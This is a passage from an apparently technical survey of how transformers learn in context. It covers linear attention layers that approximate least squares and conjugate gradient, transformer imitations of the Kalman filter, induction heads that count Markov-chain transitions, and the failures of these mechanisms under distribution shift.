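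Because of the near-zero entries, the layer computes the two coefficients separately. It computes the coefficient of $y_{T-1}$ from products of neighbouring observations, which change sign on average when $W$ does. It computes the coefficient of $y_{T-2}$ from squares and from products of observations two places apart, which keep their sign on average. The rotation rule $y_{t+1} = 2\cos\theta\, y_t - y_{t-1}$ has the same structure, since replacing $W$ by $-W$ reverses the sign of the first coefficient and leaves the second at −1.

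The pattern appeared in all four settings, with windows of up to four in two of them and up to three in the others. It was faintest for non-symmetric matrices with a window of three, where some entries that should be zero reached 0.03 and the largest entries were only 0.12.

For a window of one, the trained weights also had the form in the theorem, but their size is less convincing. Two settings differed mainly in the range of the entries of $c$, which was four times smaller in one than in the other. Smaller observations require a larger step, but the product of the learned weights was 0.08 in the setting with the smaller range and 0.53 in the other. Training may have stopped well before reaching the best step size.

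### The proposed link to conjugate gradient

The trained layers with longer windows don't take a plain gradient step, because they have sizeable weights that a gradient step would set to zero. Vladarean and colleagues compare them to preconditioned conjugate gradient, the solver that MesaNet uses with an added matrix $P$ to correct for differences in scale. Let $g$ be the gradient of the inner objective at zero and $H$ its matrix of second derivatives, which is the covariance of the windows. Two steps of the solver and the trained layer give these coefficients:

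$$\tau_1 P H P g + \tau_2 P g \quad \text{(solver)}, \qquad P H q + \xi_1 P g + \xi_2\, p \quad \text{(layer)} .$$

The second terms match up to scale. The first terms would match if the layer's vector $q$ pointed in the same direction as $Pg$, but $q$ is fixed in the weights and $g$ varies with the sequence. Vladarean and colleagues therefore measured how closely $PHq$ and $PHPg$ align. They used averages of $H$ and $g$ over batches of 16,000 sequences. For a window of four, the cosine similarity (1 for vectors in the same direction) was 0.88 in one setting and 0.93 in another.

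These numbers are weaker evidence than they look. Averaging over $W$ and $-W$ makes half of the entries of $g$ zero, and the checkerboard pattern then leaves both vectors with only two sizeable entries out of four. The comparison is effectively between two directions in a plane, where two random directions have a cosine of at least 0.88 about one time in six. The averages also don't show how well the vectors align within individual sequences.

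The remaining term, $p$, has no counterpart in the standard solver. It resembles the correction directions that some generalised versions add, and in a further test it appeared to reduce the remaining error. But the solver computes $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ from each problem by division, which a linear attention layer cannot perform. Vladarean and colleagues call their results preliminary, and the link to conjugate gradient is an interpretation that has not been proved.

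Multilayer transformers have more capacity for such calculations. *How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?* (2023) constructs one that performs regularised least squares on a window of $k$ past elements and nonlinear features of them.

### Constructions that imitate the Kalman filter

Two papers show that transformers can approximate the Kalman filter itself, but both constructions have information that a model reading an unfamiliar sequence lacks.

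*Can a Transformer Represent a Kalman Filter?* (Goel and Bartlett, 2023) builds one softmax attention layer for one known system, with $W$, $c$ and the gain written into the weights rather than learned. The layer receives its own past state estimates along with the observations and applies the Kalman update to each pair. It then averages the results, giving most weight to those closest to the newest one. Making the softmax sharper brings this average as close as desired to the newest update, and the error stays within the chosen bound at all times.

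The layer's value matrix performs the Kalman update, so attention mainly needs to preserve it. If the layer looks back only one step, it matches the Kalman filter exactly. Softmax is therefore compatible with filtering, but a new system would require new weights.

Akram and Vikalo (2024), in *Transformers as Implicit State Estimators*, instead include $W$, the noise variances and the measurement vectors in the prompt along with the observations, so one set of weights can serve many systems. They break the Kalman recursion into multiplications, divisions, transposes and weighted sums, each of which an attention head can approximate. Their algorithm uses 17 of these operations per observation, mostly in sequence. For 40 observations it needs 680 operations, so the 32-layer transformers in their experiments are unlikely to follow it literally.

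### What trained transformers achieve

Akram and Vikalo trained those transformers on randomly generated systems with eight hidden dimensions. They compared the transformers' predictions directly with those of other methods, which is a stricter test than comparing average errors. When the prompt included the full system, the predictions approached the Kalman filter's as the context grew. Withholding the noise variances made little difference.

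When $W$ was also withheld, the predictions instead most resembled those of stochastic gradient descent, which ignores the hidden dynamics. With two hidden dimensions instead of eight, they again came close to those of a Kalman filter that knew the whole system. The amount of data probably explains much of this difference. In the two families of matrices tested, an 8 × 8 matrix has 29 or 36 free numbers and a 2 × 2 matrix has only two or three, while the context has at most 40 scalar observations. The prompt still included the measurement vectors in this test.

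In *Can Transformers Learn Optimal Filtering for Unknown Systems?*, Balim, Du and colleagues (2023) gave their model only past observations. They trained a 12-layer GPT-2-style transformer on 20,000 systems with ten hidden dimensions and five measurements per time step, then tested it on 1,000 new ones. After about 20 time steps, its error matched that of a Kalman filter given each system's parameters.

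The choice of systems made this easier than the dimensions suggest. The entries of $W$ were all between 0 and 1 before rescaling, and such a matrix usually has one dominant eigenvalue. Rescaling set that eigenvalue to 0.95, which typically leaves the others at about 0.2 or less. Most of the hidden state therefore fades within a few steps, and the one slow direction decays at the same rate in every system. When Balim and colleagues used upper-triangular matrices, whose effects last longer, the transformer had more trouble matching the Kalman filter.

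Tang, Ildiz and colleagues (2026) used more varied systems and a smaller transformer in *On the Generalization Properties of Selective State-Space Models for Filtering Tasks*. They drew the entries of $W$ from −1 to 1 and trained a two-layer GPT-2 model on 10,000 systems. They also trained a selective state-space model, a recurrent network whose updates depend on its input. Both models' errors leveled off after a short initial period, but the Kalman filter had the lowest error.

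| Work | What the model has about a new system | What is trained |
|---|---|---|
| Goel and Bartlett | The whole system, in its weights | Nothing |
| Akram and Vikalo, construction | The whole system, in the prompt | Nothing |
| Akram and Vikalo, experiments | Measurement vectors and observations; the rest given or withheld | 32-layer transformer |
| Balim and colleagues | Past observations | 12-layer transformer |
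| Tang and colleagues | Past observations | Two-layer transformer; state-space model |
| Vladarean and colleagues | Past observations, arranged in windows | One linear attention layer |

A transformer could match the Kalman filter's error without running its recursion. Vladarean and colleagues suggest that the transformers of Balim and colleagues may instead perform regression on a window of recent observations. They cite a theorem by Kozdoba and colleagues (2019) that, for any finite family of systems, regression on a long enough window comes as close as desired to the best Kalman filter in the family. Von Oswald and colleagues' probes fit this suggestion, since their transformer copied several past observations forward when its inputs showed only part of the state.

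Neither the Kalman recursion nor a window regression fully describes the two-layer model of Tang and colleagues. When they trained it on sequences of 30 observations and tested it on sequences of 50, its error rose after the thirtieth observation. Both methods apply the same rule at every position, so neither would get worse there.

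## Order-one sequences of discrete symbols

Text consists of symbols from a finite alphabet, and the next symbol is rarely certain. An order-one rule for symbols gives the probability of each possible next symbol, given the current one. A sequence that follows such a rule is a first-order Markov chain, and these probabilities form its transition table. If every sequence has a new table, a model has to estimate the table from the sequence it is reading, as it did with the context matrix.

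### Estimating the table by counting

In the sequence A B A A B A, the first three A's are followed by B, A and B. The simplest estimate of the probability that B follows the last A is therefore 2/3.

The plain share is overconfident when there is little data. After a single transition from A to B, it would give B a probability of 1. A prior corrects this. Let $p$ be the probability of B after A, and suppose every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely at first. After two B's and one A, the density of $p$ is proportional to $p^2(1-p)$, and its mean is 3/5. With $S$ symbols and a uniform prior, the estimate is

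$$\hat W_{ij} = \frac{c_{ij} + 1}{N_j + S} ,$$

where $c_{ij}$ is the number of times symbol $i$ came after symbol $j$, and $N_j$ is the number of transitions out of $j$. The prior has the same effect as one extra observation of every possible transition.

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) use this formula as their benchmark in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*. It is very slightly worse than the best possible predictor on their data. They draw the first symbol from the chain's long-run frequencies, so that symbol also contains a little information about the table, which the formula ignores. The difference disappears as the sequence grows.

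Counting is least squares in another notation. Write A as the vector $(1, 0)$ and B as $(0, 1)$, and let each column of $W$ hold the probabilities after one symbol. The average of $s_{t+1}$ given $s_t$ is then $W s_t$, so the chain is an AR(1) process with an unusual kind of noise. For A B A A B A, the least-squares estimator is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1/3 & 1 \\ 2/3 & 0 \end{pmatrix} .$$

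The first matrix contains the pair counts. The second is the state covariance before averaging, and it contains the number of transitions out of each symbol. It is diagonal here because each position holds only one symbol, so inverting it only requires dividing by those counts.

### Two layers that count

A transformer with two attention layers and one head in each can compute these shares. The head in the first layer scores by position alone and copies the previous symbol into each position, much like the copying step that forms augmented tokens. The head in the second layer compares the current symbol with all the copied ones:

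| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | A | B | A | A | B | A |
| Copied previous symbol | none | A | B | A | A | B |
| Same as the current symbol, A? | – | yes | no | yes | yes | no |

The second head gives equal weight to positions 2, 4 and 5 and averages the symbols there, which are B, A and B. The output is 2/3 for B and 1/3 for A.

As with augmented tokens, the first position can only copy itself, which creates a false transition from A to A in this example. One false transition has little effect in a long sequence, but here it would lower the estimate for B to 1/2. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) excludes the first position by giving it a strongly negative positional score.

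The second head is a kind of induction head. In its original form, an induction head uses only the most recent earlier occurrence of the current symbol. In the example, that occurrence is the A at position 4, so the head would predict B with certainty. Edelman and colleagues call a head that averages over all occurrences a statistical induction head.

They prove by construction that suitable weights exist. *Transformers on Markov Data* (Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar proof and adds that about $\log T$ bits of numerical precision are enough for an error of order $1/T$.

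### The same steps as in least squares

The mechanism has the same parts as the one for vectors, but the last step is much easier:

| Step | Vectors | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Stored at each position | The element and its predecessor | The symbol and its predecessor |
| Matched | Current element with stored predecessors, by dot product; scores can be any number | The same dot product, which is 1 for equal symbols and 0 otherwise |
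| Read out | Sum of the elements at those positions, weighted by score | Sum of the symbols at the matching positions |
| Corrected by | The inverse of the state covariance | One division, by the number of matches |

Linear attention would not apply the correction. In the example, it outputs $2\eta$ for B and $\eta$ for A, which is right only if $\eta = 1/3$. The correct $\eta$ depends on the number of earlier A's, so a fixed value fails for the same reason it does for vectors.

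The softmax supplies the missing division. If it multiplies the scores by a large number before exponentiating them, the matching positions share nearly all of the weight equally, so the output is an average instead of a sum. Vectors needed a separate divisor for each direction, but a symbol always lies along one axis, so the prediction needs only one column of the estimate, and that column has a single divisor.

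Softmax weights can't be negative, which prevented a single head from continuing a rotation. This constraint isn't a problem for symbols, because the correct answer is a list of probabilities, and a weighted average of observed symbols is always a list of probabilities.

### Three stages of training

To see whether training finds this mechanism, Edelman and colleagues trained two-layer transformers without perceptrons on sequences of 100 symbols. Most of their chains had two or three distinct symbols, and they drew each chain's transition table uniformly at random. The models minimised the standard cross-entropy loss on the next symbol.

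The models went through three stages. At first they gave every symbol the same probability. They then predicted each symbol in proportion to its frequency so far, ignoring the current symbol. After a long period of little improvement, the loss dropped sharply and the models began to use pair counts. After A B A A B A, the probability of B as the next symbol is 1/2 in the first stage, about 1/3 in the second and about 2/3 in the third, so the second stage moves the prediction in the wrong direction.

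Edelman and colleagues identified the stages by measuring how far the model's predictions were from each strategy's. The attention weights changed accordingly, starting out uniform. By the end, each position in the first layer attended to the previous one, and the second layer attended to the symbols that had followed earlier occurrences of the current symbol. Ten runs with different random seeds went through the same stages, though the sudden drop came at different times.

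Single-symbol frequencies are useful because a random table usually favours some symbols over others. With two symbols and a very long sequence, the average loss is 0.69 nats (units based on the natural logarithm) for uniform guessing, 0.56 for single-symbol frequencies and 0.48 for pair counts. The second stage, which uses single-symbol frequencies, therefore achieves about 60 per cent of the possible improvement. With more symbols, the frequencies become more equal and less informative, and Edelman and colleagues needed sequences 200 symbols long to make the second stage visible.

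One-layer transformers never got past the middle stage, even after eight times as much training. Adding perceptrons or changing the type of positional encoding made no difference.

*Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that Edelman and colleagues assume unlimited data. Their experiments therefore don't show how many different tables a model must be trained on before it learns to count instead of memorising them.

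### Why the model may get stuck

Edelman and colleagues explain the plateau with a simplified model that has no softmax and only two sets of weights. Its output is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t \sum_{\ell=0}^{t-1} v_\ell\, (s_{t-\ell}^\top Q\, s_T) .$$

The number $v_\ell$ sets how strongly the first layer attends to the symbol $\ell$ places back, and the matrix $Q$ determines which symbols the second layer treats as matching. If $v_1 = 1$, the other $v_\ell$ are zero and $Q$ is the identity, the model computes the pair counts. One gradient step with $\eta = 1$ gives the same counts. If instead $v_0 = 1$ and every entry of $Q$ is 1, the model counts single symbols.

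If all the entries of $Q$ are equal at the start, every symbol matches every other, so it makes no difference which earlier symbol the first layer copies. The gradient for $v$ then contains no information about the previous symbol and mostly favours $\ell = 0$. This pushes the model towards counting single symbols.

The gradient for $Q$ is more useful from the first step. For two symbols and long sequences, Edelman and colleagues calculate that the diagonal entries of $Q$ grow about four times as much as the others. Once $Q$ distinguishes matching symbols from the rest, copying the previous symbol starts to reduce the loss, and after the second step $v_1$ is the largest of the $v_\ell$. On this account, the plateau lasts until the second layer has learned enough to give the first layer a useful gradient.

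An experiment by Edelman and colleagues supports the idea that single-symbol frequencies are a distraction. They varied the training tables between two extremes. At one extreme, A and B had nearly the same successor probabilities, so pair counts predicted the next symbol hardly better than frequencies did. At the other, the tables were nearly symmetric, so A and B were about equally common and frequencies were useless for prediction. Models trained near the symmetric extreme learned much faster and had no long plateau, even when tested on the original distribution.

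But making the tables exactly symmetric also makes pair counts more useful. They then lower the loss by 0.19 nats compared with frequencies, up from 0.08 with the original tables. This larger gain could speed up training by itself, so the experiment doesn't show that the distraction causes the delay.

The simplified model also represents the full transformer imperfectly, because it spent little or no time in the middle stage during training. Edelman and colleagues believe the same mechanism operates in the full transformer, but say the evidence that the second layer learns first is less clear there.

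They also prove that two gradient steps can train the simplified model to use pair counts, under a curriculum whose second step uses only symmetric tables close to 1/2. In the main text, they say that the first step needs the larger learning rate and suggest this as one reason why the second stage takes longer. But the proof uses a rate of order $1/T^2$ for the first step and a larger rate, of order $1/T$, for the second, so it doesn't support this explanation.

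### A convergence theorem

Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, prove that training can find the whole two-layer mechanism. Their setting is more general than a Markov chain. Each position has at most one parent, an earlier position whose symbol determines the probabilities of the symbol at the later one. The pattern of parents is the same in every sequence, and the model has to learn it in training. In a Markov chain, the parent is always the previous position. In a prompt of separate input-answer pairs, each answer's parent is its input.

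They train two matrices and fix everything else in the form they had observed in trained transformers. The first matrix has a score for every pair of positions and determines what the first layer copies. The second has a score for every pair of symbols and determines what the second layer matches. Training uses the population loss and has two phases:

1. The position scores start at zero, and the symbol scores start at a small multiple of the identity. Gradient descent changes only the position scores.
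2. Gradient descent then changes only the symbol scores.

The theorem also needs these assumptions about the random tables, for some constant $\gamma > 0$:

- Every probability in the table is at least $\gamma/S$.
- The next symbol depends on the current one by more than a minimum amount, which $\gamma$ also sets.
- Renaming the symbols doesn't change the distribution of the tables.
- Averaged over all tables, every probability is $1/S$.

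For a Markov chain whose length $T$ is large enough compared with $S$ and $1/\gamma$, the first layer ends with at least $1 - O(1/T)$ of its attention on the previous position. The loss exceeds the lowest possible value by at most a constant times

$$\frac{\log T}{T^{c\gamma}} ,$$

where $c$ is an unspecified positive constant. The theorem thus guarantees that the error vanishes in long sequences, but if $\gamma$ is small it may do so very slowly. Because the trained model only counts, Nichani and colleagues can extend the guarantee to unfamiliar tables whose probabilities are all at least $\gamma/S$.

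Uniformly random tables don't strictly satisfy the first assumption, because their probabilities can be arbitrarily close to zero. Nichani and colleagues say that such tables meet the assumptions with probability 0.99 for a suitable $\gamma$.

### Why the gradient favours the previous symbol

The proof shows that the gradient for the position scores measures how much information one symbol carries about another. Passing information through an intermediate step can't increase it (the data processing inequality), so a symbol's parent always carries at least as much information about it as any symbol that influences it only through the parent. The parent's score therefore grows fastest, until nearly all the attention is on the parent.

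For two symbols the calculation is short. Let $a$ be the probability that A repeats and $b$ the probability that B repeats, and let $\lambda = a + b - 1$. A positive $\lambda$ means that symbols tend to repeat, and a negative one means that they tend to alternate. The influence of a symbol on the one $\ell$ places later is proportional to $\lambda^\ell$. The symbol to be predicted depends on the current one in proportion to $\lambda$, so the gradient for looking back $\ell$ places is proportional to the average of $\lambda^{\ell+1}$. If $a$ and $b$ are uniformly random, this gives:

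| Places back | Average of $\lambda^{\ell+1}$ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/6 |
| 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/15 |

The previous symbol gives the strongest signal. Looking back an even number of places gives no signal on average, because the contributions from repeating and alternating tables cancel out.

The same cancellation helps explain a pattern that Edelman and colleagues found. Shortly before the loss suddenly dropped, their transformers began to give more weight to the symbols one, three, five and so on places back, although only the previous symbol is useful. Averaging over $W$ and $-W$ similarly put zeros in alternate positions of the weights for hidden-state sequences.

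The calculation also shows how the starting weights matter. In Nichani and colleagues' first phase, the second layer already weakly matches equal symbols, so the gradient for the first layer points to the previous symbol from the beginning. In Edelman and colleagues' simplified model, the second layer must first learn to match. Nichani and colleagues' theorem therefore skips the part of training that may cause the plateau. The convergence theorem for the gradient step similarly starts from weights that already have the right form.

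In the second phase, the symbol scores grow to order $\log T$. They have to grow with the sequence length because a softmax always gives some weight to positions that don't match, and a longer sequence provides more data for detecting the resulting error.

Nichani and colleagues also trained all the weights of two-layer transformers together, for about 131,000 steps of gradient descent. The trained weights had the form that the theorem assumes, with small values elsewhere. So the two phases and the fixed weights probably simplify the proof but aren't necessary for training to succeed, though no theorem yet covers joint training.

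### Smoothing the counts

A softmax that matches perfectly returns the plain share, 2/3, and not the better estimate of 3/5. D'Angelo and colleagues show that the same circuit can also produce smoothed estimates. For an order-one chain, their construction gives symbol $i$ the probability

$$\frac{e^{\kappa}/S + e^{\beta} c_i + c'_i}{e^{\kappa} + e^{\beta} N + N'} .$$

Here $c_i$ counts how often symbol $i$ came after the current symbol, and $c'_i$ counts how often it came after any other symbol. $N$ and $N'$ are the totals of these counts, and $\beta$ is the score for a match. $\kappa$ is the attention score of the special start token that often begins texts given to language models. The terms with $\kappa$ are present only if the sequence begins with this token.

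Without a start token, increasing $\beta$ moves the prediction from single-symbol frequencies toward pair counts. After A B A A B A, the probability that the next symbol is B is 2/5 for $\beta = 0$, which is B's share of positions 2 to 6. It is 0.61 for $\beta = 2$ and approaches 2/3 as $\beta$ grows. If the current symbol is new, there are no matches, and the model returns the frequencies of the other symbols.

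With a start token, the model can reproduce the uniform prior. If $\beta$ is large and $\kappa = \beta + \log S$, the start token has the same weight as $S$ matching positions and contributes equally to every symbol. In the example, this adds one observation each of A and B, so the estimate is 3/5. If the current symbol hasn't appeared before, the model assigns probability $1/S$ to every possible next symbol.

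In D'Angelo and colleagues' experiments, trained transformers used whichever kind of smoothing was available. Models with a start token matched the best possible predictor when the columns of the table were independent, while models without one relied on soft matching. Soft matching makes sense for short sequences, but if $\beta$ stays fixed, the estimate doesn't converge to the true table. For example, when half of the past transitions match the current symbol, $\beta = 2$ leaves about 12 per cent of the weight on the others, however long the sequence is.

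The amount of smoothing should depend on the distribution of the training sequences. *Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026) tested this in the simpler case of independent coin tosses. One transformer was trained only on coins with a probability of heads of 0.2 or 0.8, and the other on coins of every bias. On new coins with a bias of 0.2 or 0.8, the first model's total loss over 256 predictions was 2.293 bits lower than the second's. The exact Bayesian calculation gives a difference of 2.290 bits, which agrees well within the measurement error, so each model had learned how much weight to give its observations.

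### Tables whose columns are related

Counting treats each column of the table separately, so it doesn't use what followed B to predict what will follow A. This is the best approach only if the columns are independent. Feder and Urbanke built order-one chains in which the columns are dependent, and compared transformers with a Bayesian predictor that is given the process that generates the tables but not the table for the current sequence.

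In one experiment, each of 64 symbols stood for a pair of values from 1 to 8, and each value in the pair followed its own Markov chain. The transition table therefore had 112 free parameters instead of 4,032. Each symbol stood for the same pair in every sequence, so the model could store the assignment in its weights. Two-layer transformers came close to the Bayesian predictor, with a largest gap of 0.124 bits per symbol. Four-layer models trained on the same amount of data reduced the largest gap to between 0.04 and 0.05 bits.

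The task is harder if the assignment also changes from one sequence to the next. Feder and Urbanke used 16 symbols for this test, with one half of the pair taking two values and the other eight. They measured the extra loss compared with a predictor that knows the table:

| Predictor | Extra loss after 1,024 symbols, in bits |
|---|---|
| Counting each column separately, with a uniform prior | 0.124 |
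| Two-layer transformers, two runs | 0.143 and 0.134 |
| Eight-layer transformers with more training, two runs | 0.040 and 0.040 |
| Bayesian predictor that knows how the tables are generated | 0.038 |

The two-layer models did slightly worse than plain counting and showed no sign of using the hidden pairs. The eight-layer models must have used them, because their error was a third of the error from counting. But they also trained on four times as many sequences, so their advantage over the two-layer models could come from depth, training, or both.

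In another test, all the columns were variations on one unknown distribution. Seeing what follows one symbol then helps to predict what follows the others, which matters most when the current symbol is new. Feder and Urbanke found that transformers gained about as much from this information as the Bayesian predictor did. The induction head therefore describes well what two layers learn when the columns are independent, but not everything that transformers can learn from order-one sequences.

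Feder and Urbanke suggest that attention collects the relevant counts and the perceptrons turn them into a forecast. This is plausible, but they compare predictions rather than weights, so their loss measurements don't test it directly.

### When the previous symbol is not enough

Copying only the previous symbol fails if the next symbol depends on several earlier ones. In a chain of order $k$, the model has to find earlier places where the last $k$ symbols all match. The obvious extension uses $k$ heads in the first layer, one for each distance back. Edelman and colleagues trained models with three heads per layer on chains of order two, and these models learned first single-symbol counts, then pair counts, then triple counts. Their single-head models never got past pair counts.

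Rajaraman and colleagues found that the number of heads limits transformers less than this suggests. After longer training, their transformers with one head per layer learned chains of order four with two layers, and chains of order eight, the highest order tested, with three layers. Their models also had perceptrons and layer normalisation, which Edelman and colleagues' models lacked, so training time may not be the only reason for the difference.

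Rajaraman and colleagues construct one-head transformers without those components. The depth of these transformers grows with $\log k$, because each layer can double the number of past symbols stored at a position. Their published count of $\lceil \log_2(k+1) \rceil$ layers would give one layer for order one, so it appears to leave out the final matching layer. They also prove that, with layer normalisation, three one-head layers are enough for any order.

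The three-layer construction stores the last $k$ symbols as a single sum, with weights of 2, 4, 8 and so on from the newest to the oldest. With the newest symbol first, the history A, B, A becomes 10 for A and 4 for B, and no other history of three symbols gives the same pair of numbers. A plain dot product between these sums can be higher for a different history than for an exact match. For example, A, B, A has a dot product of 116 with itself but 140 with A, A, A, whose sum is 14 for A and 0 for B. Layer normalisation scales every vector to the same length, so an exact match always has the highest dot product.

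The construction has constant depth, but its weights grow exponentially with $k$, and each parameter needs a number of bits proportional to $k$. The theorem shows only that suitable weights exist, and Rajaraman and colleagues leave the question of training open.

They also prove that one layer is too few for chains of order three, unless the number of heads or the embedding size grows almost in proportion to the sequence length. The proof doesn't cover order one, so the evidence that one layer fails there comes from Edelman and colleagues' experiments.

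A fixed copying pattern also fails if the relevant distance changes from one sequence to the next. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) studies sequences in which each new symbol depends on one of the last $m$ symbols, chosen at random. The probabilities of choosing each distance differ between sequences, but the transition table is always the same, so the model can store the table in its weights but has to infer in context which distances matter.

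The three-layer construction first treats all distances as equally likely. For each past symbol, it calculates the probability that the source lies at each distance. Suppose there are two possible distances, and the table gives the observed symbol a probability of 0.6 after the symbol one place back and 0.2 after the symbol two places back. The distances then get probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. The construction averages these probabilities over the sequence, multiplies the averages by a learned number and applies a softmax to estimate the probability of each distance.

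This is one step of mirror descent, a variant of gradient descent that keeps the estimates positive and makes them add to one. D'Angelo and Flammarion prove that the result approximates the best possible predictor to first order. Transformers they trained from scratch had similar predictions and attention patterns, and deeper ones performed about as well as several steps of mirror descent.

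## Behaviour outside the training distribution

A trained model can contain a sound procedure for estimating $W$ and still fail on sequences unlike those it trained on, because the procedure includes constants that training fitted to its own data. How badly it fails depends on what has changed:

1. The sequence has a new $W$ from the training distribution.
2. It has a $W$ from outside the support of that distribution, so training could never have produced it.
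3. Its starting distribution or noise level is different.
4. It is longer than any training sequence.
5. It comes from a process of another order, where the next element depends on more than the current one.

Only the last four are distribution shifts. The first is ordinary in-context learning, the subject of nearly all the results so far. But the first two are hard to tell apart when a model trains on a limited number of rules. If a model trains on only 100 matrices drawn from a distribution, a new draw comes from the same distribution, but the model has never seen it and may have memorised the 100.

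### What the one-layer formula implies

For the single linear layer that Zheng and colleagues train, most of the answers follow from the prediction formula for noise-free sequences:

$$\hat s_{T+1} = W \Big( \frac{p^*}{T-1}\, C \Big) s_T, \qquad C = \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} s_t s_t^* .$$

The formula holds for any $W$, including matrices that never appeared in training. Training fixes only the scale $p^*$. The numbers in this subsection come from the formula, not from experiments. Zheng and colleagues tested their layers on sequences of the same length and kind as those in training.

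Suppose every training sequence starts with one coordinate at 1 or −1 and the rest at zero. Then $p^* = 1$, and the layer predicts every training rule perfectly. If the test sequences start at 2 or −2 instead, $C$ is four times as large, so the predictions are four times too large, and an element that should be 2 comes out as 8.

A change in $W$ can do more damage. All the training matrices have eigenvalues of modulus 1. For a start of size 1 and an eigenvalue of modulus $r$, the ratio of the predicted element to the true one after $n$ transitions is the average of $1, r^2, r^4, \dots, r^{2(n-1)}$:

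| Modulus of the eigenvalue | Ratio after 10 transitions | Ratio after 100 transitions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.013 |
| 0.9 | 0.46 | 0.053 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.01 | 1.10 | 3.1 |
| 1.1 | 2.7 | about 9 million |

With a modulus of 0.5, the predictions shrink to about 1.3 per cent of the true values after 100 transitions. The first transition is enough to determine the eigenvalue in every row, but a longer context makes the prediction worse because the layer divides a sum over the transitions by their number, and nearly all of that sum comes from the first few.

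The prediction can also be wrong when $W$ preserves length. Let $W$ rotate the plane of the first two coordinates by 90 degrees. This matrix isn't diagonal, so it lies outside the training set. Starting from $(1, 0)$, 100 transitions give $C = 50I$ in that plane, and the prediction has the right direction but half the right length. The length is halved because the rotation spreads the signal equally over two coordinates, while the training matrices kept it all in one.

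The layer trained on Gaussian starts is imperfect even without a shift, with 40 per cent of the squared error of always predicting zero. Let $r$ now be the variance of the starts at test time divided by their variance in training. For long sequences, the relative error becomes

$$1 - 1.2\,r + 0.6\,r^2 ,$$

which is lowest at $r = 1$. If the standard deviation doubles, $r$ is 4 and the error is 5.8 times that of predicting zero. If it halves, the error is 0.74 times that of predicting zero.

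This layer handles longer contexts well if the rule and the start are of the kind used in training, because it divides its sum by $T - 1$. Sander and colleagues' layer doesn't divide its sum, so the step size that works best for sequences of up to 50 elements in five dimensions, 0.0265, makes predictions 5.3 times too large on average at 200 elements.

A process of another order has no $W$ to put into the formula, but the layer still computes the same weighted sum. In the sequence 1, ½, −½, −1, −½, ½, 1, …, for example, each element is the previous one minus the one before that. The layer with $p^* = 1$ predicts the next element as about a quarter of the current one. Exact least squares on neighbouring pairs would predict half of the current one, which still has 75 per cent of the squared error of predicting zero. More layers can't reduce this error much, because the inner objective is defined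 only over order-one rules.

### Covariate shift in regression

Zhang and colleagues prove a similar brittleness for regression on independent pairs. After training on long prompts, their single linear layer predicts

$$\hat y = x_{\text{query}}^\top \Lambda^{-1} \Big( \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} y_i x_i \Big),$$

where $\Lambda$ is the covariance of the training inputs and $M$ is the number of examples in the test prompt. The weights store $\Lambda^{-1}$.

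Zhang and colleagues distinguish three kinds of shift. In a task shift, the relation between inputs and answers changes. The layer tolerates this well, since its formula works for any linear rule. If the answers aren't linear in the inputs, the prediction approaches that of the best linear rule. In a query shift, only the final input comes from a new distribution, and the layer tolerates this too if the query is independent of the examples. In a covariate shift, the example inputs change, and the layer fails. If all inputs are $c$ times larger than in training, the predictions are $c^2$ times too large, whereas least squares would be unaffected. Zhang and colleagues note that Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) had seen the same failure in complete trained transformers, so it isn't limited to the simplified layer.

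The same factor $c^2$ made the AR(1) layer's predictions four times too large. In an AR(1) sequence, the three kinds of shift are no longer separate. Changing $W$ usually changes the covariance of the inputs too, so a harmless task shift can become a harmful covariate shift. The query is also the last element of the sequence, so it is never independent of the examples.

An obvious remedy is to vary the covariance during training. Zhang and colleagues analyse this case, with a new variance $\lambda$ for each coordinate in each prompt. For long prompts, the trained layer multiplies that coordinate's contribution to the answer by

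$$\frac{\mathbb E[\lambda^2]}{\mathbb E[\lambda^3]}\, \lambda ,$$

which is right only for one value of $\lambda$. If the variances follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, the fraction is 2/6, and the average prediction is a third of the truth.

The same expression gives the ratio of 1/5 for AR(1) sequences with Gaussian starts. In this case $\lambda$ is the squared starting value of a coordinate, and the fraction is 3/15 for a standard Gaussian. Varied training data cannot help a layer that cannot use the variation.

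*Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) describes a linear transformer that runs repeatedly on a regression prompt before it gives its answer. Training it with more repetitions improved its results outside the training distribution, even when its loss within that distribution was already zero. The paper's explanation is that longer computation moves the model towards a general gradient-descent solver. A model can therefore reach zero loss on the training distribution without having learned a general solver.

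### What a guarantee over a set of rules covers

Cole and colleagues measure the largest error over all matrices in a set, so their bound for deep transformers holds even for the least favourable rule in it. The bound depends on which matrices are in the set, not on how often each occurs. If scalar rules near 0.3 are common in one collection of sequences and rules near 0.8 are common in another, the same bound covers both.

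A model can have a low average loss and still predict poorly on sequences from a rare rule. If a rule generates one sequence in 1,000, the error on its sequences could be 100 times the typical error and raise the average by only about 10 per cent.

But the guarantee holds only under the theorem's assumptions: the chosen bounds on the eigenvalues, one noise level, sequences that start at zero and a prediction at the last position. The theorem shows only that suitable weights exist. The number of layers also grows with the sequence length, so the theorem doesn't describe one fixed transformer on longer and longer sequences.

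The algorithm behind such a guarantee can fail near the edge of the set. With the best fixed step for scalar rules between 0.2 and 0.9, each round of Richardson iteration multiplies the error at $w = 0.9$ by −0.67. Once $w$ exceeds about 0.917, the factor falls below −1 and the error grows with every round. The error also grows at $w = 0.9$ if the noise variance rises by more than 20 per cent.

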